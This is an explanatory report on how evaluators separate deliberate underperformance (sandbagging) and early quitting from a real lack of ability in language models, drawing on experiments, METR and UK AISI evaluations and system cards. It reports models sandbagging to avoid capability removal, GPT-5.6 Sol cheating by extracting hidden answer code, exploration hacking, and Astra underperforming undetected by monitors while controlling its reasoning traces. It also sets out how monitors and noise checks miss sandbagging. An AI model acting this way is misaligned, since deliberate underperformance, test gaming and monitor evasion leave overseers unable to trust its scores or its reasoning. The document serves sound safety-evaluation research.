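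If a model already stops before using its full budget, raising the budget makes no difference, so a flat result doesn't show whether more work would have helped. To test for early quitting, the evaluator has to keep the model working past the point where it would normally stop.

### Making the model continue

In *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need*, Iacobacci, Qian and colleagues (2025) set a minimum reasoning length for three small models. Whenever a model started to finish before reaching the minimum, the system inserted the word "Wait" so it would continue. The table shows the percentage of 2024 AIME problems solved.

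| Minimum reasoning tokens | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no reasoning) | 23 | 23 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 47 | 33 | 33 |
| 6,000 | 63 | 43 | 40 |
| 10,000 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 20,000 | 73 | 60 | 47 |
| 24,000 | 67 | 60 | 40 |

All three models gained a lot at first and then levelled off or declined. The exam has only 30 problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points, and the later declines could be due to chance.

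Models sometimes solved more problems when the researchers split the same number of tokens across several attempts. Each model made three attempts of 6,000 tokens, then used another 6,000 to combine the results into one answer. Qwen3-8B solved 80% of the problems this way, compared with 67% in a single attempt of 24,000 tokens. Qwen3-4B rose from 60% to 70%, and the third model stayed at 40%. A plateau in one long attempt therefore doesn't prove that the model can't do better.

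Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probability. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly everything right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. The reasoning traces suggest that it kept trying to use the irrelevant numbers.

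The experiment's results also differed depending on whether the model or the researchers set the length of its reasoning. In one version, the researchers sampled five responses to each question without mentioning a budget and ranked them from shortest to longest. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% among its shortest responses to 30% among its longest. In a second version, they asked the model for more or less reasoning, and this pattern did not appear. R1 may have written longer responses when it was already confused, in which case the length didn't cause the errors. But the requests changed the length only modestly, so the second version was a fairly weak test.

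A decline in accuracy can also be reversible. On another of Gema and colleagues' tasks, predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led models to rely on misleading details, and a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), an audio model's accuracy collapsed as its reasoning grew longer. After training that rewarded the reasoning process as well as the answer, accuracy rose with reasoning length, peaking at 76.5%. An evaluator who tested only the original model might have mistaken a training problem for a capability limit.

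None of these methods would help much against a sandbagging model, because it could generate any number of extra tokens and still give the wrong answer.

### Changing what the test seems to be for

If a model underperforms because of a test's apparent purpose, changing that apparent purpose should change its score. One way is to disguise test questions as ordinary requests. In one trial, three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, received a system prompt with instructions to answer wrongly whenever a question looked like part of a developer's pre-release testing. The models answered 200 biosecurity questions, written once in formal language and once in the casual style of a chat user. Accuracy was at least 50% lower on the formal versions. Without the instruction, the wording made little difference.

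These models had instructions to look for exactly the difference the trial measured, so the result doesn't show that a model with its own reasons to sandbag would be fooled by the disguise. In early attempts, the disguise also failed when a casually worded question came with multiple-choice options, because models still recognised it as a test. Competition mathematics or a long programming task would be even harder to disguise as casual conversation.

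Another approach keeps the questions the same and changes the stated consequences. In *Propensities Please*, researchers prompted Kimi K2.6 to pursue a goal and conceal it. They then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions, sometimes with a note saying that the test was a proxy for dangerous capabilities and that a high score would count as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi never sandbagged without the note, but it sandbagged on 43% of the questions with it.

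The other questions show how this kind of test can miss sandbagging. On about half of the questions, Kimi's reasoning expressed doubt about the note, and in nearly all of those cases it answered honestly. When it believed the note, it nearly always underperformed. After the researchers fine-tuned Kimi on invented documents that supported the note's claims, the sandbagging rate rose to 96% with the note and stayed at zero without it.

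An evaluator who tells a suspect model that its score has no consequences faces the same difficulty, because the model may not believe it. Even after the additional training, the researchers say, a null result doesn't rule out that a model is hiding something, because the training may have failed to change its beliefs or the incentive may have been too weak. The training also often damaged the models' reasoning, which could make a capable model look incapable, so the researchers had to add another training step to limit the damage.

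Incentives might also affect early quitting. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues tested this in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), using five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and about 1,300 tasks ranging from programming to creative writing. They put a short message before each task. Some messages encouraged the model, offered a $1,000 reward or threatened punishment, while others called the task meaningless or too difficult to be worth the effort. Another language model then scored the responses for quality, effort and several other features.

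The discouraging messages reliably reduced effort, performance and response length. The encouraging ones had mixed effects, and when they helped, they tended to raise the effort score more than overall performance. Threatening to take money away worked better than offering it, except with Llama 3.1.

It was therefore easier to make these models do worse than to make them do better. They may already have been close to the best performance a prompt could produce, or a promised reward may have little influence on a language model. The discouraging messages may also have worked as instructions, since one said outright that there was no point in trying hard. Nahum and colleagues suggest that some apparent performance limits may come from too little effort. Their scores can't test this well, because a judge may give a fuller response more credit for both effort and quality. If an evaluator offers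 a reward and the score doesn't change, that is weak evidence about the model's limit. A more practical step is to remove any wording that makes the items on a hard test sound hopeless.

### Unlocking a hidden ability

Fine-tuning is a more forceful form of elicitation because it changes the model itself. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. They then tested whether fine-tuning could recover the hidden ability without the password.

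Training on a single correct example usually restored most of the lost performance on tasks that needed a long answer, such as programming and mathematics. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from.

Demonstrations of math problems at one level of difficulty also recovered ability at the other levels. An evaluator reading an accuracy curve could therefore train a suspect model on easy items and check whether its accuracy also rises on the hard ones.

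The quality of the demonstrations mattered. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often got the answers wrong, the locked models did better than Llama but usually fell well short of their full ability, however many examples they were given.

Without good demonstrations, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning, which lets the model try many answers and reinforces the successful ones. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes succeeded. One of the methods generated 640 solutions in each round and trained on the best 64. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will almost always produce a correct solution in such a round, but if it succeeds only once in 10,000, about 94% of rounds would contain none. The researchers saw this problem in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it hardly ever found a right answer.

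Greenblatt and colleagues had added their locks to finished models, so they also asked whether the locks were unrealistically shallow. In an experiment with tiny models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but they did eventually recover.

### When honest models improve too

In their auditing game, Taylor and colleagues trained each suspect model repeatedly on one demonstration per test, a successful transcript from a stronger model. This fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hidden-code test, and the researchers confirmed that result only after the game.

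Some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on the graduate-level science questions, and the small model the blue team knew to be honest gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. The method may have exaggerated such gains, because the team kept whichever stage of training gave the biggest improvement on the test.

As with person-fit, false alarms matter most when sandbagging is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that the training raises every sandbagging model's score by at least 10 points and does the same for one honest model in five.

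| Share of models that sandbag | Sandbagging models flagged, out of 1,000 tested | Honest models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 198 | 5% |
| 5% | 50 | 190 | 21% |
| 40% | 400 | 120 | 77% |

The bottom row has the same share of sandbagging models as the auditing game. A stricter threshold would make flags more reliable. If four-fifths of the sandbagging models but only one honest model in 50 gained 20 points or more, a flag at that threshold would be right about two-thirds of the time in the 5% case. But it would miss the other fifth of the sandbagging models.

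False alarms matter less if the evaluator only wants to know what a model can do. Baobab's extra 10 points were evidence that its first score was too low, whatever the reason. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that developers focus on removing underperformance through training, which may be easier than identifying which models underperform on purpose. But the evaluator still needs to know the cause to decide whether to trust the model on tests where no demonstration is available.

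### Adding noise to the weights

Adding random noise to a model's weights normally makes it perform worse. But if the model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt the suppression of its ability before destroying the ability itself. Its score would then rise at first and fall as more noise was added.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested this by adding noise in 100 steps of increasing strength and repeating the process with five different random patterns. They then calculated an improvement ratio:

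φ = m/b

Here b is the model's accuracy without noise, and m is the best accuracy of any noisy copy. A ratio of 1 means noise never helped. The table gives some of the results.

| Model and test | How it came to sandbag | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructed to | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Instructed to | 1.05 | 2.48 |
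| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instructed to | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, school math | Password-locked | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral Large, school math | Read a note about consequences | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio was higher for the sandbagging version of every model on every test. But it is hard to compare across models because it depends on the starting score. A model that starts at 8% can improve tenfold, while one that starts at 90% can improve by a factor of at most 1.11.

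Mistral Large is the most interesting case because nobody told it to underperform. The system prompt instructed it to do its best, but the model then read a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It solved about two-thirds of 30 problems. Two of its noisy copies solved all 30 and no longer mentioned the note in their reasoning.

Taking the best of many copies can make noise look helpful by chance. If a model had a two-thirds chance of solving each of 30 problems, it would average 20 right, and the best of 100 independent runs would typically get about 26, a ratio of 1.3. Chance is a much less likely explanation for a perfect score, which a single run would get about once in 190,000 attempts.

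Adding noise can also restore effort. When Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, was told to do badly at school math, it usually skipped the working and guessed. The noisy copies that scored well tended to be the ones that wrote out their working again. For this model, counting tokens would have revealed the sandbagging about as well as adding noise did.

Noise worked much less well on the auditing-game models. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game and found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where Cedar or Oak was sandbagging, compared with 1.04 where the models performed well. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model. In models that were only prompted to sandbag, the ratio had typically been about 2. Tice and colleagues had anticipated that noise may damage the skills a difficult test requires before it disrupts the sandbagging.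 An evaluator therefore learns very little when noise doesn't raise a model's score.

A more precise change may succeed where random ones fail. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, studied three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In their account, the early layers of the network encode an intention to sandbag along a single direction in the model's internal activity, and a later layer uses it to produce the answer. Resetting the activity along that direction to its honest value at one layer in between restores the full ability. An evaluator would need to know the honest value, which may be difficult with a model that has never been seen to behave honestly.

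### Did training reveal the skill or teach it?

If fine-tuning raises a model's accuracy on hard items from 10% to 50%, the model may have had the skill all along or may have learned it during fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the capability itself. For example, the prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. Demonstrations in a prompt may also reveal a skill or teach it, and the more of them a model needs, the more likely they taught it something.

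Training on even one demonstration can improve a model's score beyond what it could already achieve. One of the tests in the auditing game was tic-tac-toe against a program that always replied to the same moves in the same way. After training on a single successful game, most of the models scored close to 100%, since they could repeat the moves. On the hidden-code test, Oak gained 35 points from one demonstration but only 13 from its password. The training must have done more than undo the sandbagging, so the gain overstated how much Oak had been holding back.

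An evaluator can look for signs of teaching by testing the model on items that weren't in the demonstrations. Training on one graduate-level science example also raised Cedar's scores on the hidden-code test by 17 points, and a science question can't have taught it much about computer security. But this check can wrongly suggest sandbagging or miss it. The small honest model gained 10 points on reasoning tasks after training on a programming example. Oak sandbagged on only one test, and training on the others barely improved its score there.

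A capable model might also resist. Taylor and colleagues describe "exploration hacking", in which a model fails so consistently that reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. A model might instead perform well on tasks that look like training and continue to sandbag elsewhere. The locked models did neither, because their training gave them a habit of underperforming rather than a goal to protect. They may therefore be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own reasons.

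Evaluators most need these methods on the hardest items, where they are also most difficult to apply. Nobody can write a correct demonstration for an unsolved problem, and reinforcement learning provides little training signal if the model never succeeds. In Greenblatt and colleagues' math experiment, training on easier problems got the model to solve harder ones, but the researchers already knew that it could solve them. If the same training doesn't change the hard end of a new model's curve, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the training failed to elicit it.

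## How do evaluators deal with low effort in practice?

Evaluators mostly deal with low effort by allowing large token budgets and reading some of the failed runs. These checks can catch broken tasks and runs that ran out of tokens. They are much less effective against sandbagging, and evaluators seldom publish the figures a reader would need to work out why a model failed.

### METR's accuracy curve

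METR gets its time horizons from a curve of model accuracy against human completion time. It says its suite has about 230 tasks, and it runs each model six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. It reports both a 50% and an 80% horizon.

METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and found a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. The curve has only two parameters, so these two figures determine all of it, including predicted success rates of about 88% on 15-minute tasks and 29% on eight-hour ones. For the same reason, METR (2026) warns that the 80% horizon isn't a fully independent estimate.

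A fitted curve like this hides unusual patterns in which tasks a model fails. If a model failed some easy tasks on purpose and still solved harder ones, the curve would become flatter but keep its ordinary shape. An evaluator looking for selective underperformance would have to check the results task by task, which is possible because METR publishes its raw data.

### Was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max holding back?

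METR checked several ways it might have underestimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's agent software use more tokens per action. It then recalculated the horizon at smaller budgets, counting unfinished runs as failures. Tokens beyond the first 5 million helped only modestly, and METR concluded that a larger budget was unlikely to make much difference.

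Like any test that only raises the budget, this check can't detect early quitting. But METR noticed that some models' scores jumped just before the tokens ran out, when its software reminded them to submit. Those models evidently had solutions they hadn't submitted.

The software around the model affected the result more than the last few million tokens did. METR tried OpenAI's own Codex agent software on a slightly different set of tasks and estimated a horizon of less than an hour. An evaluator who had used only that software might have attributed the low estimate to the model rather than to the setup.

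METR also read many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some failures looked genuine, but others came from tasks that were ambiguous or that assumed tools the agent didn't have. Leaving out seven problematic tasks raised the model's horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR cautions that this procedure is biased, since METR looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same 28% without those tasks, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

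METR looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. Only 31 came from capability tests, a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. The others came from tests of harmful or subversive behaviour. A monitor based on GPT-5 checked 51 of them, including all 31 from RE-Bench, and flagged seven. METR's staff read those seven and judged them all false alarms.

The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging in an earlier test. If it did equally well on real cases, a model that sandbagged in one run in 20 would still have about a 29% chance of going undetected across all 31 RE-Bench runs. So this check could rule out frequent sandbagging that the model reasons about openly, but not occasional sandbagging.

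METR therefore relied on other evidence too. OpenAI said it hadn't artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities or trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, although METR didn't verify this. The score also fitted the trend from earlier models and was consistent with results on other benchmarks. METR concluded that significant sandbagging was unlikely, but described its evidence as weak.

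### When a failure is really cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
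| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

When METR marks a run as a failure for cheating, the model might still have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving those runs out doesn't fix this, because it removed all the data for several long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and its task suite is in any case unreliable above 16 hours. Its published report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no token budget and describes no check for sandbagging. METR judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

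### How much does a larger budget add?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has studied token budgets more systematically. In March 2026 it published work with the security company Irregular on models attempting hacking tasks. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate.

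In June, a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task. The table compares each benchmark's usual published budget with the study's budget. Where published budgets vary, the table gives the highest.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
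|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The researchers also included 71 hacking challenges with a budget of 50 million tokens. All ten models tested on these were still improving when they reached the limit, so their scores are only lower bounds.

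The size of a gain also depends on the starting budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The table shows small gains for these benchmarks because their usual budgets were already large enough to capture most of this rise.

Small token budgets lower accuracy most on the hardest tasks. For each task, the institute found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. This minimum rose nearly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs for the task, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the accuracy curve falls just as it would if the model lacked the ability.

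A larger token budget can greatly lengthen time horizons. For the best models on the institute's hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### Keeping the model at work

McFadyen and colleagues also made it hard for the models to quit early. After each submission, the software prompted the model to refine its answer or try something different, up to 999 times. Unless the model learned that its answer was right, the run ended only when the tokens ran out or another AI model judged three submissions in a row to be equivalent.

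In half of the runs, the models got no feedback on whether their answers were right. Even so, on many tasks where the first submission was wrong, at least one later submission was right. Counting these later successes added 12.7 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, 9.3 on Humanity's Last Exam and 8.4 on TerminalBench.

The researchers gave credit if any submission was right, and extra guesses raise the chance of that, so not all of these gains are evidence of early quitting. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, models that reached a correct answer generally kept it, so most of the 12.7-point gain there probably came from work that a model would have skipped if the run had ended with its first submission. On HealthBench, though, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

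The study also reports why runs ended, which is unusual. Without feedback, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam ended in repetition and 2% ran out of tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% ran out of tokens, so the token limit may have caused more of the failures there.

A model that repeats itself in one attempt may still find a new approach in another. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten attempts and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath it rose by only about three points, and three of the newest models did worse, perhaps because each attempt had too few tokens to finish.

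### How OpenAI tests for sandbagging

AI companies report safety tests in system cards, which they publish with major models. In a preview card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted scores across several effort settings instead of giving a single number. Such a plot shows whether more thinking still raises the average score on a benchmark, but not which items improved.

OpenAI also has outside organisations test its models. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 2025, GPT-5 sandbagged during some evaluations to avoid having capabilities removed and so protect its ability to pursue a long-term goal. Goals in the system prompt strongly influenced how deceptively it behaved. A later Apollo test of GPT-5.6 Sol was harder to interpret. Forkast, a news site, reports that the model tried to game the test, but in about 70% of the samples where it did so, it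 was completely wrong about what the test measured. A model that misreads a test could raise or lower its score for reasons the evaluator never considered.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the most worrying result. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform, the model did so without alerting monitors built specifically to detect sandbagging. Because Astra was following an instruction, the test shows that it can sandbag undetected but doesn't show that it is inclined to.

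OpenAI acknowledges that a model's actions alone can't conclusively separate deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. The model's reasoning trace may help, but Astra has far more control over its trace than earlier models had. OpenAI asked models to follow odd rules while reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. In traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 managed this 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When asked to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

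This control also affects effort curves. In one evaluation, just learning that a monitor would read its reasoning could make Astra shorten it disproportionately. An evaluator who saw only the token count might mistake this for giving up early.

There are still limits on what Astra can conceal. OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers that spring, reports that the most advanced models also needed written reasoning for hard tasks. But Astra can do much more without it than earlier models could. The card cites tests by the UK institute suggesting that the time horizon without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

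When Apollo tested Astra, 41.1% of samples at the second-highest effort setting and 50.6% at the highest contained reasoning that stated the model was being evaluated. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model is.

Refusals are easier to handle than sandbagging because evaluators can usually recognise them. In some of its tests for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI counts each refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. The same method wouldn't work for suspected sandbagging, because counting every wrong answer as a success would give every model a score of 100%.

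### Lower scores for unpleasant users

Most experiments on sandbagging train a model to underperform, tell it to, or give it a reason to. In 2026, researchers looked for underperformance without any of these. They wrote two versions of each of 494 HealthBench questions, which asked the same medical question but differed in whether they made the user look bad. In one pair, a woman asked about her husband's slurred speech, which she had noticed while sorting receipts. The receipts were for a charity drive in one version and for donations she had been pocketing in the other.

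The researchers excluded refusals and answers that dwelt on ethics. In the remaining answers, models scored lower when the user seemed to be a bad person. They gave shorter answers that covered fewer points, but the advice they gave was no less accurate. Versions modified not to refuse behaved similarly, so ordinary refusal training doesn't easily explain the result.

The effects were small and not always consistent. HealthBench also tends to score longer answers higher, which would exaggerate the harm from omissions. In reviews of scientific literature, models cited fewer papers for unpleasant users, though again not consistently. On multiple-choice questions about weapons, the models that formatted their answers properly did equally well for both kinds of user. Small programming tests also showed no difference.

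This may not be sandbagging, since nothing shows that the models were trying to look less capable. They may have been partly refusing without saying so. Either way, an evaluator who writes test prompts in the voice of a criminal could slightly underestimate a model on open-ended questions. A multiple-choice test probably wouldn't show the problem, because a model can't give only part of a one-letter answer.

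### What a report could show

Evaluators already have much of the information needed to explain a failure. In 2025, UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests for problems such as refusals and faulty tools, and encouraged other evaluators to do the same. But it also notes that evaluators don't consistently publish even their token limits. McFadyen and colleagues report stop reasons for each benchmark and how many tokens successful runs used on easier and harder tasks, but their main results don't break down the failed runs by difficulty.

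A short table could fill this gap. The example below uses invented numbers for one model, with 100 runs at each level and a budget of 5 million tokens. Token figures are medians, in millions.

| Human time | Solved | Tokens when solved | Tokens when failed | Failed: model stopped | Failed: budget ran out | Failed: refusal or fault | Solved on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 92 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 94 |
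| 15–60 minutes | 70 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 22 | 5 | 3 | 86 |
| 1–4 hours | 41 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 14 | 42 | 3 | 67 |
| Over 4 hours | 8 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 80 | 9 | 3 | 11 |

For the last column, the evaluator repeats all 400 runs with 15 million tokens and prompts the model to continue whenever it tries to stop. Only the final answer counts, so that extra guesses don't inflate the score. This can be affordable, since runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost UK AISI about $10 each on average in the March study, and 400 of them would cost about $4,000. A randomised budget design would separate the effect of the token budget from the effect of the prompts, but it would need more runs.

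The solved column falls steadily, but in the rerun the model solved many tasks it had failed before. For tasks of one to four hours, most failed runs had used up the budget, and the rerun solved 26 more. For tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, the rerun solved 16 more, although only eight runs had run out of tokens or ended in a refusal or fault. Much of that gain probably came from making the model continue, which suggests that it had quit early.

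On the longest tasks, the model usually stopped with most of its budget unused. When made to continue, it solved only three more, which could easily be chance. Either incapacity or sandbagging could explain this result, so the evaluator should state below the table how many transcripts were checked for sandbagging, how many flags were confirmed, and how often the monitor catches known cases. For METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, these figures would be 51 transcripts, seven flags, none confirmed, and a 79% catch rate on artificial examples.
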